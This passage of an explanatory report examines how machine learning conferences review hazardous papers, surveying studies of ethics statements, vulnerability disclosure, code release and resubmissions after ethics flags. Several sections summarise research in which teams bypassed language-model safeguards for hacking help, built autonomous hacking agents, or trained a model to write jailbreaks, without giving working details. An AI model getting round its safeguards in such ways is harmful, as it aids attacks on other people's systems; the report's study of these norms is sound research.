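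The pool grew to 641 ethics reviewers in 2025, more than 11 times ICML's 56 in 2026, although the two conferences received similar numbers of submissions. Even if ICML used only one ethics reviewer per paper, it would have much less choice when a paper needed unusual expertise.

For 2026, NeurIPS asked volunteers to nominate themselves. Its public call did not name any field in which it especially needed help. The first week of the two-week main ethics review period coincided with ICML, which many machine learning researchers attend.

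ACL has tried to build a standing pool of ethics reviewers instead. The *Ethics Chair Handbook*, written for ACL's 2025 conference, sets a target of at least 150 active reviewers, with two per paper where possible. The chairs aim to screen flagged papers within 48 hours. If the number of papers needing a full review stayed at its 2024 level of 75, no reviewer would have to read more than one or two.

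A large pool of ethics reviewers may still lack the right specialists. NAACL's 38 ethics reviewers in 2021 came from 22 countries because the chairs wanted a range of cultural perspectives. They had research experience in the effects of language technology on society. This made them well suited to judge whether a study treats a minority language fairly, but it didn't ensure that any of them could assess a hacking tool.

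Ethics reviewers also need time to read. In 2021, NeurIPS did not require them to read papers in full, and hoped the paper checklist would direct them to the relevant passages. Bengio and colleagues found that the checklist's pointers were not enough, and that reviewers usually had to read the whole paper to judge whether authors had reflected properly. At ICML in 2026, technical reviewers had to read the main text but not necessarily the appendices. Attack papers often have their detailed instructions in an appendix, so a technical reviewer could follow the rules without seeing the most dangerous part.

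### AI-written reviews

According to CSPaper's unofficial account of the 2025 ICLR town hall, which gives no figures, the organizers had noticed a growing number of ethics reviews written by language models.

Some technical reviewers use language models. In a survey that Kim and colleagues conducted after ICML 2026, 22.5% of reviewers who had agreed not to use language models admitted using one. Among those allowed limited use, 36.5% reported at least one use that the rules forbade. Many respondents blamed their workload. Kim and colleagues treated ethics reviewing as a separate role and did not ask about it. ICLR ran two AI-text detectors on all the reviews for its 2026 conference, but its published account gives no results for ethics reviews.

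A language model might help fill gaps in reviewers' expertise, since it can explain an unfamiliar attack to a philosopher or suggest misuses that a technical reviewer has not considered. It could also write a plausible paragraph about risk for a paper that nobody has read carefully. Kim and colleagues found that reviewers under the permissive policy wrote reviews 5.5% to 7% longer, while paper scores and decisions hardly changed. They did not report whether the policy affected ethics flags, so there is still no evidence on whether reviewers who use language models notice hazardous papers more or less often.

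## What authors write about misuse

Reviewers who work outside a paper's specialty depend on its authors to explain the risks. Several research teams have checked how well authors do this by sorting what published papers say about ethics or harm into categories and counting the results. The earliest studies cover all kinds of papers at NeurIPS, while later ones focus on attack papers and AI agents built for hacking.

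### From compulsory to optional statements

NeurIPS required an impact statement in every accepted paper in 2020. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected all 1,898 in *AI Ethics Statements*. They treated any statement of more than 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. About 10% of papers opted out, for instance by writing "not applicable", which NeurIPS allowed for theoretical work. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applied ones. The average statement was 169 words, and a count of positive and negative words suggested that authors wrote more about benefits than harms.

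For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a random sample of 300 statements and grouped passages by theme until further reading added little. Efficiency came up in 30% of the statements, bias in 24% and privacy in 19%. Misuse by malicious people was also a recurring theme, though they give no count for it. Some authors put their only warning near the end of an otherwise positive statement, such as a remark that any method of this type could have military uses. Others argued that they had only improved an existing technique and so had given bad actors nothing new. That may be true of a single paper, but many small improvements can together make a weak tool dangerous.

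Authors had little incentive to write better impact statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Most of those who submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from anyone outside the author team. More than 75% believed the conference had not taken the statements into account at all. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." The survey was small and went out through mailing lists, chat groups and social media, so it probably drew people with strong opinions in both directions.

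When NeurIPS made the broader impact statement optional in 2021, most authors stopped writing one. Liu and colleagues searched that year's accepted papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 of them, or 32.9%. They then coded a random sample of 231. Authors mentioned malicious users in 14% of these statements and proposed a measure to reduce some harm in 11%. Five papers (2.2%) had put such a measure into practice. If papers without a statement proposed no measures, fewer than 4% of all accepted papers proposed one. Authors named few kinds of misuse, mainly deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, but also biochemical weapons.

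The drop from about 90% to 33% is good evidence that a conference's rules affect what authors write. Part of the drop may be due to a harder question, since authors could fill a 2020 statement with benefits, but in its 2021 guidance the conference asked about negative effects. Authors could also answer in the new paper checklist. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of a field with milder hazards, criticizes this arrangement because readers rarely see the checklist and its length makes ethics look like bureaucracy.

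### Attack papers at NeurIPS 2020

Hazardous papers are a small part of these general samples. For *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) looked specifically at research on attacks. They searched the titles of papers accepted in 2020 for terms such as "poison", "steal" and "attack", checked the 154 results by hand and kept 91. These papers covered ways to fool a model with crafted inputs, tamper with its training data or copy it without permission, as well as defenses against these attacks. All but three had an impact statement. At least two people coded each paper and discussed any disagreements until they agreed.

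Of the 88 statements, 58 mainly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. Only 45 discussed any negative effect, and 23 (26%) named a security harm, most often malicious use of the published attack. Five considered whether conducting the research was ethical.

These numbers are low for a field that studies attacks, but the sample includes both attack and defense papers, and the published totals do not separate them. Researchers have less misuse to discuss when they make an image classifier harder to fool than when they find ways to fool it.

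Shared assumptions may explain some of the silence about misuse. In 62 statements, the authors treated robustness, the ability to withstand attack, as desirable whatever the system was for. In 38, they described attackers as bad and defenders as good, and they rejected that view in only eight. Researchers who share these assumptions and think publishing an attack helps defenders may feel that an attack paper needs no further justification.

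Albert and colleagues would like researchers to develop more of some kinds of attacks, such as tools that help people evade facial recognition, and they worry that the field's outlook prevents this. Their coding of 91 papers reflects that interest, since they recorded who funded each paper (32 had military funding) but not whether the authors had warned the owner of a vulnerable system or released their code.

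### Naming a risk and reducing it

Two later studies did record such steps. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024. They found the papers by searching the archive of the computational linguistics conferences for "security" together with the names of several types of attack. In each paper they looked for an ethics section, then checked the introduction, conclusion and limitations, and finally searched for words that suggest a discussion of ethics. They estimate that the sample covers at least 35% of the security papers at the field's main venues.

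Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics at all, and 37% mentioned misuse. Papers on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, mentioned it most often, and papers on inputs designed to fool a model mentioned it least.

Authors who discussed harm disagreed about whether their work could cause any. Some claimed their work carried no risk, usually because they were proposing a defense, and one team considered its defense impossible to misuse. Another team warned that criminals could study its defense to find a way around it. Lent and colleagues doubt that the misuse checklist from Kaffee and colleagues would settle such disputes, because researchers who publish attacks would have to answer "yes" to most of its questions about possible harm.

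In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) cover research much closer to the invented hacking agent. They coded 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduce a system in which a language model chooses and carries out attacks on computers. They found 35 in an index of published research and another 19, mostly preprints, by following citations to two early papers, one of which they had written. Happe coded every paper on eleven points and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then coded the same papers as a check, and both authors reviewed the discrepancies.

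Researchers who build hacking agents seem fairly willing to admit that others could misuse them. They discussed ethics in 37 of the 54 papers and acknowledged possible misuse in 31 (57%), but they reported a specific measure against it in only eight (15%). Happe and Cito counted three kinds of measure: reporting a flaw, restricting access to the code for security reasons, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. If general security advice also counts, the total rises to 17. Of the 31 papers that acknowledged possible misuse, 15 offered neither a specific measure nor general advice.

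Precautions during the experiment were much more common. In 49 papers (91%), the authors described at least one, such as running the agent on an isolated network or having a person approve its commands. These precautions keep the agent from damaging the wrong computer during testing, but they don't stop someone who downloads it later from misusing it. A careful account of an isolated network could easily reassure a reviewer about the release of the code, which is a separate danger.

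Authors mentioned both good and bad consequences in 24 papers, but they compared the two and explained why they had gone ahead in only four. In only two papers, authors noted that future language models would make the agent easier to abuse. This is a serious omission because anyone can connect an agent designed around a weak model to a stronger one, so a risk assessment that was accurate at publication may be far too low two years later.

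In a rough comparison from the same study, preprints discussed ethics and misuse about one and a half times as often as peer-reviewed papers, but the samples were small and the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison shows no sign that peer review pushed authors to write more about misuse. However, most of the peer-reviewed papers appeared at security, networking and general computing venues, so the result may not hold for NeurIPS or ICML.

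Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks and other tests of what existing models can do, so their figures cover people who build hacking tools. People who only measure dangerous capabilities may behave differently. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for papers on biological hazards.

### Who warned the owner?

None of the 80 language-security papers reported coordinated vulnerability disclosure. This is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. If 5% of such papers reported it, a random sample of 80 would have less than a 2% chance of including none of them.

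The choice of targets partly explains the result. Some researchers attacked small models they had trained themselves. Many others attacked BERT and RoBERTa, free language models that are now well behind the state of the art but still widely used. Lent and colleagues think these researchers should still have told the companies behind those models about the flaws. Authors who attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, did not mention disclosure either.

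Researchers who build hacking agents may find flaws to disclose in both the software the agents attack and the language models that run them. Only one of the 54 papers reported new software vulnerabilities, and its authors told the companies concerned. In nine papers, researchers bypassed a language model's safeguards to get its help with hacking, and none mentioned telling the model's provider. In three papers, researchers did contact providers, but about dangerous capabilities they had observed rather than a bypass. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers have come to see bypasses as a normal by-product of the work. If so, authors may leave them out of an ethics statement without meaning to hide them.

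AI companies have not made reporting easy. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports. Only 18% explicitly addressed AI flaws. Among policies that did, the likelihood of accepting a report depended heavily on its subject:

| Type of problem | Share in scope |
|---|---|
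| Copying a model by questioning it | 90% |
| Inputs designed to fool a model | 80% |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in material the model reads) | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's safeguards) | 27% |

A researcher who discovers a jailbreak may find that the vendor does not want a report. Failing to mention vendor notification is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness in a jailbreak paper than in a paper on model copying.

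Lent and colleagues describe other obstacles. Fixing a flaw in a model may require expensive retraining, and a free model may have no maintainer. Reviewers in the field also like to see an attack tested on many models, and each additional model means another organization to contact and wait to hear from.

They still recommend trying to contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and recording the attempt in the paper. For a free model, that could mean posting a notice on the site that hosts it. As a good example from outside their sample, they cite a team led by Nicholas Carlini that found a way to steal part of a commercial language model. The team reported the attack to OpenAI and published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

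### Released and withheld code

The two studies differ on whether authors should publish their code. Lent and colleagues found that 36% of the papers in their sample were effectively closed, with no code, a dead link or an empty repository, and they regard this as a failing. They argue that criminals will take the time to rebuild an attack from its description, while defenders are too busy to do the same. Happe and Cito treat published code as a hazard. Of the 54 papers in their sample, 21 (39%) released the agent's code, and another six left out the full code but printed the instructions that make the language model attack. Only four (7%) cited security as a reason for withholding the code or limiting access to it.

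Each view suits the papers it came from. Code that demonstrates a weakness in a language model lets other researchers test their own models for the same weakness, but a hacking agent is a finished tool for breaking into other people's computers. The number of papers that release code is therefore not a measure of responsibility unless one also knows what the code does.

The remaining 23 papers did not mention whether the code was available. Some authors may have withheld it out of caution without saying so, and others for commercial reasons or because it was too untidy to release. To test how much this matters, Happe and Cito made a deliberately generous count. They assumed that every silent author had withheld the code to prevent abuse, accepted general security advice as a countermeasure, and took laboratory precautions as a sign that the authors recognized the danger. On those assumptions,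 52 papers counted as recognizing the risk and 38 as acting on it, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Authors who released code or attack instructions acknowledged misuse more often (in 19 of 27 papers) than those who did not (12 of 27). They may have expected reviewers to question the release and prepared an answer. A frank paragraph about misuse is not a sign that the authors withheld the dangerous part.

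### The comparison with computer security

Lent and colleagues present computer security as the field with better habits. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* can be used to check this claim, because its team read all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. Several people coded the first 460 papers and compared their results. One person coded each remaining paper, and the lead author rechecked a random tenth of the total.

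Authors did not discuss ethics in 839 papers (73%), which looks worse than the result for language security. However, most of these papers were proofs, system designs or methods of finding flaws, and did not report a specific vulnerability or involve human subjects. Authors who studied people discussed ethics in 102 of 116 papers (about 88%), compared with 213 of the remaining 1,038 (about 21%). University ethics boards probably explain much of the difference.

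Computer security does stand out on disclosure, which the coders found mentioned in 257 papers (22%). They did not count how many papers had a vulnerability to disclose, so the share of authors who met the duty is unknown. But the contrast with none out of 80 is large, and it fits the idea that security researchers are trained to report flaws. They were less used to weighing harm in general, and only 159 papers (14%) discussed the balance of risks and benefits.

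The table sets the four samples of security and attack research side by side. A dash marks something the coders did not count.

| Sample | Papers | Any discussion of ethics or impact | Misuse or security harm | Contact with an affected company | Code released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and defenses, NeurIPS 2020 | 91 | 97% | 26% of statements | – | – |
| Language security, 2019–2024 | 80 | 49% | 37% | 0% | About 64% |
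| Hacking agents, 2023–2026 | 54 | 69% | 57% | 7% | 39% |
| Computer security, 2024 | 1,154 | 27% | – | 22% | – |

The misuse column can't be read as a trend over time, because the coders used different definitions and misuse is more obvious in a program that breaks into computers than in a defense for an image classifier. The 97% in the top row is due to the NeurIPS rule. None of the security conferences required a discussion of ethics in 2024, though some have since begun to. Happe and Cito calculate that only 37% of the hacking-agent papers have the separate ethics section that two of these conferences now require. They expect authors to satisfy the new rules mostly by describing harms, which is easier than preventing them.

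### What the interviews add

Coding a paper's text captures only what its authors chose to print. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* also reports interviews with 24 security researchers, who described a good deal of ethical thought that never reached their papers. Many considered ethics while designing a study, in conversation with colleagues, lawyers or the operators of the systems involved. Several had abandoned projects. One had wanted to reproduce sophisticated cyberattacks but could not see how to do it responsibly on a university network. Coding misses the most cautious decisions, because a study that is never conducted leaves no ethics statement to count.

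The interviews also suggest that researchers can include a statement without much thought. Some participants kept a section on ethics or disclosure in the template they use for every paper. One senior researcher opposed requiring such a section in all papers, arguing that it would become boilerplate and lose its value for the papers that need it. People who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so these accounts may overstate how much the field cares about ethics.

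The coders read published papers, usually in their final versions, which also makes it hard to know whether conference review works. They could not tell whether authors had added a warning on their own initiative or because a reviewer asked. They also saw none of the papers that conferences rejected and nobody published.

### Standard phrases in recent attack papers

Attack papers by unrelated teams often contain much the same statement. The authors concede that someone could misuse their method, explain that their purpose is defensive, and refer to responsible disclosure. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), which presents a program that attacks language models automatically, has all three elements. Its authors state that they reported every vulnerability to the model providers before publication. They may well have done so, but a coder could only confirm this, or learn whether anyone fixed the vulnerabilities,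 by asking the providers. The appendix containing their statement also includes the code for a successful attack.

Formulaic answers can still contain useful information. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) describes an attack on AI agents that use add-ons called skills, which operators distribute through online marketplaces. In the NeurIPS checklist, its authors support their claim to have followed the Code of Ethics by saying that they ran all experiments in closed test environments and gave the affected marketplaces time to fix the flaw. They also mention controlled access as a safeguard. This is more than most builders of hacking agents reported, and each point is specific enough for an ethics reviewer to follow up. They add that the submitted files preserve their anonymity, which peer review requires but which does not protect anyone from the attack.

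Other statements are harder to classify. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained a language model to write jailbreaks, because ordinary models often refuse to, and tested it on chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The jailbreaks succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the successful requests, reasoning that their exact wording could help people abuse the chatbots. But the paper lists the trained attacker, whose only function is to write such requests, among the items it releases. The paper would count as withholding material for security reasons under one coding scheme and as releasing an attack tool under another.

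Owiredu-Ashley did not notify any of the three companies, reasoning that the general tactics were already well known and the study had found no new technical flaw. This is defensible, especially as so few vendors accept reports of jailbreaks. But Owiredu-Ashley explains the decision under the heading "Responsible Disclosure" and invokes the norms of responsible disclosure to justify what the paper withholds. The phrase therefore appears several times in a paper whose author warned nobody. The coders of the 1,154 security papers looked for mentions of the same phrase, so their count of 257 may include some papers like this one.

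## What ethics reviewers ask for and what authors change

Researchers have to read the reviews, the authors' replies and more than one version of a paper to find out whether a warning about misuse was the authors' own idea or a reviewer's. Liu and colleagues read the public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021 and the replies to them. Nishi and colleagues compared flagged papers that ICLR had rejected, or that their authors had withdrawn, with later versions.

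### Requests at NeurIPS 2021

The NeurIPS ethics chairs gave Liu and colleagues links to 50 papers with 96 ethics reviews in total. The papers included every accepted paper that had been through ethics review, plus rejected papers whose authors had chosen to make their reviews public. NeurIPS accepted about 42 flagged papers that year, so only about eight of the 50 can have been rejected.

The team read most of the reviews together to work out categories, tried them on a sample, revised them and then coded all 96 reviews. A review could fall into several categories.

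| What the ethics reviewer did | Reviews | Share of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended adding material | 64 | 66.7% |
| Recommended identifying or discussing an issue | 49 | 51.0% |
| Recommended steps toward reducing harm | 26 | 27.1% |
| Raised a policy matter, such as missing ethics board approval | 21 | 21.9% |
| Described the issue as common to a whole subfield | 14 | 14.6% |
| Recommended removing material | 6 | 6.3% |

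Ethics reviewers recommended additions more than ten times as often as removals. Liu and colleagues describe four of the six recommended removals. In one, the ethics reviewer wanted an example attack taken out of a paper that presented a way to copy a model by querying it. The other three involved a withdrawn dataset, experiments on predicting whether faces are attractive, and unnecessary details of gender in a dating example.

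The 27.1% for reducing harm includes some fairly mild requests. One ethics reviewer wrote that the authors would ideally have a defense ready when they demonstrated their privacy attack, but would otherwise accept "a more robust discussion of potential protection mechanisms". Another reviewer, assessing a different paper, told the authors that they did not have to fix the ethical concerns, only explain how those concerns affected the value of their model.

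Bengio and colleagues mention that some ethics reviewers recommended restricting the distribution of data or code, running additional experiments or switching to another dataset. They do not report how many recommended restricting distribution, the measure most relevant to a hazardous paper.

Ethics reviewers usually addressed the concern that had led a technical reviewer to flag the paper. Liu and colleagues found that 86 of the 96 ethics reviews overlapped at least partly with that concern. This count may be too high, because they assumed a match whenever the technical reviewer had given no reason for the flag.

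The public reviews may understate how severe ethics reviewers were. They make up about a fifth of the 452 or more ethics reviews that NeurIPS received that year, and most concern accepted papers. An objection that an attack was too dangerous to publish would be more likely to appear in the private reviews of rejected papers. Liu and colleagues count 215 rejected papers with private ethics reviews, but that figure equals the 265 flagged papers minus the 50 public ones, so it probably includes withdrawn papers and some that never got an ethics review.

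### Hazards that belong to a whole subfield

In 14 reviews, ethics reviewers described a paper's problem as part of a larger one in its subfield, and some gave this as a reason not to reject the paper. One paper was about a common type of image generator, and its authors admitted that people could misuse it. The ethics reviewer replied that the risk was not unique to this work and "does not preclude acceptance". Another reviewer used the same reasoning to defend a team that had trained its model on questionable but widely used image collections.

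Authors also make this argument. Liu and colleagues often found it in impact statements, where authors use it to claim that their paper adds no new harm and to imply that no single team can be expected to solve a problem the whole field shares.

The argument that a paper adds little to an existing hazard is partly fair. If a hundred teams publish similar image generators, rejecting one of their papers punishes that team and protects nobody. But the argument can also excuse a lot of gradual progress toward something dangerous. Suppose 20 papers each raise a hacking agent's success rate by three percentage points, taking it from 10% to 70%. Each team could truthfully say that its own paper added little, and a committee that accepted this defense every time would not object to any of them.

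Not every ethics reviewer accepted the argument that a problem was not specific to the paper. When one paper's authors were told that their model needed huge amounts of data, they replied that every other approach did too. The ethics reviewer called this an important first step that did not address the core issues. Another ethics reviewer agreed that a medical paper's privacy problems came from its general method, which trains a model across several institutions, but still asked the authors to explain how the problems applied to their own use of patient data.

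Liu and colleagues suggest that authors state which harms are specific to their paper and which apply to the whole subfield, starting with the specific ones. For a paper on a hacking agent, this would mean comparing the new agent with existing ones. If the new agent breaks into far more systems, that increase is specific to the paper.

### What authors promised

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public ethics reviews (58%), and in all 56 replies they were open to at least some of the suggestions. Bengio and colleagues counted 140 replies to the conference's 452 ethics reviews, which leaves about 84 replies to the other 356 reviews, or 24%. The two teams may have counted replies differently, but the gap is large. Authors with a good chance of acceptance had more reason to answer, and those with poor technical scores may already have given up on the conference.

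Many authors defended their work while agreeing to change it. They pointed to its benefits in 15 of the 56 replies and narrowed its intended use in 12. One team, for example, said it did not want anyone to use its model in a product. Authors corrected something the ethics reviewer had written in 11 replies and cited earlier research to justify a choice in six. One of the teams that cited earlier research had used a withdrawn image dataset because an ICLR paper had used it, and promised to replace the dataset.

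Readers can check whether a dataset was replaced, but promises about attacks were vaguer. One paper dealt with reconstructing a neural network by sending it queries, which could help someone steal a commercial model. Its authors agreed that the dangers were "very real" and said they would add some of the discussion to the final version. They also said they would "formulate new directions towards mitigating such attacks", a promise they could keep with a single sentence about future research.

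Liu and colleagues coded the replies but did not check them against the final papers. The conference checked only the eight papers it had accepted conditionally. It ultimately accepted all eight, so their authors presumably did what the chairs required. These papers are the best evidence from 2021 that ethics review can change a paper, but Bengio and colleagues do not describe the conditions or say whether any of the eight was an attack paper.

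### Tracing rejected papers from ICLR

Nishi and colleagues studied what authors do after review. They chose ICLR because it releases all its submissions and reviews. They collected 47,893 submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026. The 2021 reviews had no public flags, so the results begin with 2022.

They narrowed the collection in several steps:

1. They searched the reviews for ticked ethics boxes and found 2,498 flagged papers.
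2. They kept the 1,857 that ICLR had rejected or the authors had withdrawn.
3. They looked for later versions in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work. Authors often change a paper's title or coauthors, so the team searched for variants of the title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. This produced 6,618 candidates.
4. They ranked the candidates by similarity and publication year and kept the 601 best matches.
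5. They read each pair of papers and confirmed 446 resubmissions.

For each resubmission, the four researchers found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They coded a change as "mainly rhetorical" if the authors had revised their claims or their discussion of limitations and harms but not the work itself. Changes to procedures covered matters such as consent, access, release and oversight, while changes to methods covered data, models, evaluations and experimental design.

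| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34.3% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 12.8% |
| Primarily procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Primarily methods | 5 | 1.1% |
| Total | 446 | 100% |

Authors left the flagged methods and procedures unchanged in 370 cases (83%). In the other 76 (17%), they made changes such as adding a safety evaluation, obtaining consent or ethics board approval, removing information that identified people, or changing who could access the data.

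Nishi and colleagues are disappointed that so many authors changed only their wording. But the ethics reviewers at NeurIPS had mostly asked for changes to wording. If reviewers at ICLR made similar requests, an author who did what a reviewer wanted would often be counted in the "mainly rhetorical" row. Some of those 153 resubmissions may therefore reflect what reviewers ask for more than how authors respond.

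The 217 papers with no observable change are harder to excuse, because their authors did not add even a paragraph about the concern. Some authors may have thought, perhaps correctly in some cases, that the flag was a mistake.

The coders met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed. Some cases must have been close. For example, if authors add a sentence saying that their code is available only on request, one coder might label it a change to the text and another a change to the release.

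### Concessions that disappeared

To learn why authors changed so little, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers. They found that authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and conceded some points, but some of these concessions did not appear in the later version. They attribute this to reviewers losing leverage. During the discussion period, a reviewer can raise a score in return for a promise. After a rejection, the authors submit to new reviewers, who may never hear of the promise or notice the problem.

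New reviewers could easily miss it, given that a second committee at NeurIPS in 2021 repeated only about 13% of the first committee's flags.

The team noticed that some papers lost a concession, but it does not report how many of the 25 did. It chose the papers to cover different outcomes rather than at random, so they can't be used to estimate how common such losses are. In 11 papers the authors seemed to have changed the research, in eight they had changed nothing, and in six the practice at issue was already in place.

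Nishi and colleagues invited 25 authors to an interview, and three agreed. One said the resubmission was "mostly similar", with another table and more metrics, and complained that reviewers repeated objections to passages the authors had already revised. Another, who compared peer review to a "coin flip", had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

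The remaining participant had accepted several of the reviewers' points as fair. The team cut the disputed part of the paper, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation. Despite these changes, the participant said the main criticism was about presentation and called peer review "an editorial process". A coder comparing the two versions would see a large change in the data and could easily attribute it to the flag.

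Three volunteers are too few to represent authors across 446 papers, and none of the published quotations concerns an attack or a dangerous capability. The quotations do suggest that an author can revise a paper heavily after review without changing their mind about the research.

#### The disrupted 2026 cycle

ICLR 2026 accounted for 1,100 of the 2,498 flagged papers (44%), and its review process was disrupted midway through the discussion period. According to ICLR, someone exploited a flaw in the review website and leaked the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organizers reset all scores to what they were before the authors replied, froze the discussion and assigned a new area chair to each paper.

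From then on, reviewers could not reward a concession with a higher score. Authors who had already made concessions did not know this would happen, and the new area chairs could still take the discussion into account, so the leverage explanation could still hold for that year. But the largest group of flagged papers went through an unusual process.

These authors also had little time to do new research. Nishi and colleagues published their results in September 2026, less than a year after the reviews came out. Authors who only edit the text can resubmit within weeks, but a new experiment or an ethics board application may take months. Resubmissions from 2026 would therefore over-represent the papers that changed least. The published table does not separate the years, so readers cannot tell from it how large this bias is.

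### What the 17% figure can support

Nishi and colleagues have good evidence that many authors republish flagged work without changing it, but much weaker evidence about what ethics flags cause, mainly because they did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones. Researchers often add data and evaluations to rejected papers for reasons unrelated to ethics. A fair test would take unflagged papers on similar topics with similar scores and count how many gained a safety evaluation or a more restricted release. If 10% of them did, flags might account for about seven of the 17 percentage points. If 17% did, flags might have had no effect.

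Papers missing from the sample could also hide an effect. The 446 resubmissions are only 24% of the flagged papers that ICLR rejected or authors withdrew. The other 1,411 may have stayed private, reappeared in a form the search missed, or been abandoned. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that some authors may have dropped a project because of a flag, which would be the strongest possible response. If flags caused all 76 observed changes and no abandonments, they affected about 4% of the 1,857 papers. If they also caused authors to abandon every untraced project, the figure would be 80%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range is wide because the outcomes of the untraced papers are unknown.

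The search may also have matched some papers with versions that predate the reviews and so could not reflect them. Machine learning researchers often post a preprint around the time they submit to a conference, and ranking candidates by publication year would not by itself exclude a preprint posted a few weeks before the reviews. The team read every pair and may have caught these cases, but it does not mention checking dates in its description of the method.

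The roughly 641 papers that ICLR accepted are also missing. The organizers had the most power over these papers because they could make acceptance conditional on changes. A study of only rejected papers would miss any cases where the ethics process worked well on accepted ones, so it could make the process look worse than it was.

#### Flags with no basis

Some authors changed nothing because their papers had no ethical problem. At NeurIPS, about 35% of flags were false alarms in 2021, and Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent issue in 62% of the flagged datasets papers in 2022. Mistaken flags could have a considerable effect on the ICLR result. The table is based on the assumption that all authors who received one made no changes.

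| Share of flags with no basis | Resubmissions with a real concern | Share of those with changed research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 446 | 17% |
| 35% | 290 | 26% |
| 62% | 171 | 44% |

The NeurIPS rates may not apply to ICLR, and some authors probably changed their work to satisfy a mistaken reviewer. But the six papers with a practice already in place support the same conclusion. If a team had ethics board approval and forgot to mention it, the right response to a flag is to add a sentence saying so.

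ICLR gave low-scoring papers less priority for ethics review in 2023, so many authors whose papers were rejected may have received only a flag, meaning a ticked box and a remark from a technical reviewer. The 17% figure therefore mostly measures what happens after a flag, and a full ethics review by a specialist might persuade more authors.

### Hazardous papers among the resubmissions

Nishi and colleagues break down concerns by type only for the 25 papers they read closely, not for the 446 resubmissions. Four of the 25 involved harmful applications, and six involved privacy, security or safety. Some of those ten may have been attack papers, but they could equally all have been about surveillance and personal data.

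Outsiders could partly separate out the hazardous papers by using a collection of ICLR submissions on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. Each review in that collection has one field for the type of ethics flag and another for the details. Nishi and colleagues say their public code is for building and searching their own collection. To find out how often authors of attack papers changed their research, an outsider would also need the label for each of the 446 pairs, or would have to reread the pairs.

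An attack on a chatbot and a missing consent form can both be flagged under privacy and security, so the flag categories alone would not distinguish them. The written details would help where they exist, but according to CSPaper, many flags in 2025 had none.

The number of hazardous papers would probably be small. If a fifth of the 446 were flagged for inappropriate applications, as at NeurIPS, that would be about 89 papers, many of them on subjects such as facial recognition. If 30 were attack or dangerous-capability papers and their authors changed the research at the average rate, there would be five changed papers, and one or two more or fewer would noticeably alter the result.

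Hazardous papers may be easier or harder to fix than the average paper. A team that publishes an attack can use well-known remedies from computer security, such as reporting the flaw to the system's owner, without repeating the experiment. But the attack is the paper's main contribution, so removing it may leave nothing to publish, whereas a team that used a questionable dataset can replace it and still have the same paper.

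### What would count as a real change

Adding a paragraph about misuse to a paper that reveals an attack or a dangerous capability does not make the method harder to use. Four kinds of change could reduce the danger, and readers could check each to some extent.

| Change | What a reader could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure before publication | When the authors told the owner, how the owner responded and whether a fix exists | A general capability may have no owner |
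| Redaction of dangerous details | Which details are missing and why | An earlier version may still be online |
| Gated release of code or models | Who can get access, on what terms and who decides | A skilled reader may rebuild the tool from the text |
| A tested defense | How often the attack succeeds with and without the defense | The defense may fail if the attacker knows about it |

The invented paper on a hacking agent could include all four. Its authors could report the two unknown flaws to the maintainers, leave out the instructions that make the agent attack, give the code only to vetted researchers, and test whether a monitoring tool detects the agent in time.

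Nishi and colleagues' coding scheme fits some of these changes better than others. They count release and access as procedures, and evaluations as methods, so gated release and a tested defense would both qualify as changes to the research. Their definitions don't mention redaction or reports to the owner of a flawed system, so a coder might treat a new sentence about such a report as rhetorical, even if the report had led a company to repair its product.

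An irresponsible change can also look responsible when two versions of a paper are compared. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes an invented case in which a committee rejects a paper because the researchers' automated scans had crashed medical devices. The researchers had not known about the crashes and now agree that they should not have run the scans. They could abandon the work or resubmit it to another conference with entirely different reviewers. If they resubmit, they could leave the paper unchanged, delete the section on the scans and pretend they never happened, or keep the section and add a note explaining the mistake.

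If authors delete the section, they seem to have taken the criticism seriously, but readers lose the warning that such scans can crash medical equipment. If they keep it with a note, a coder might record only a rhetorical change. Similarly, an attack paper's authors could satisfy the next committee by cutting an undisclosed flaw from the paper, but the flaw would remain in the product with nobody working on a fix.

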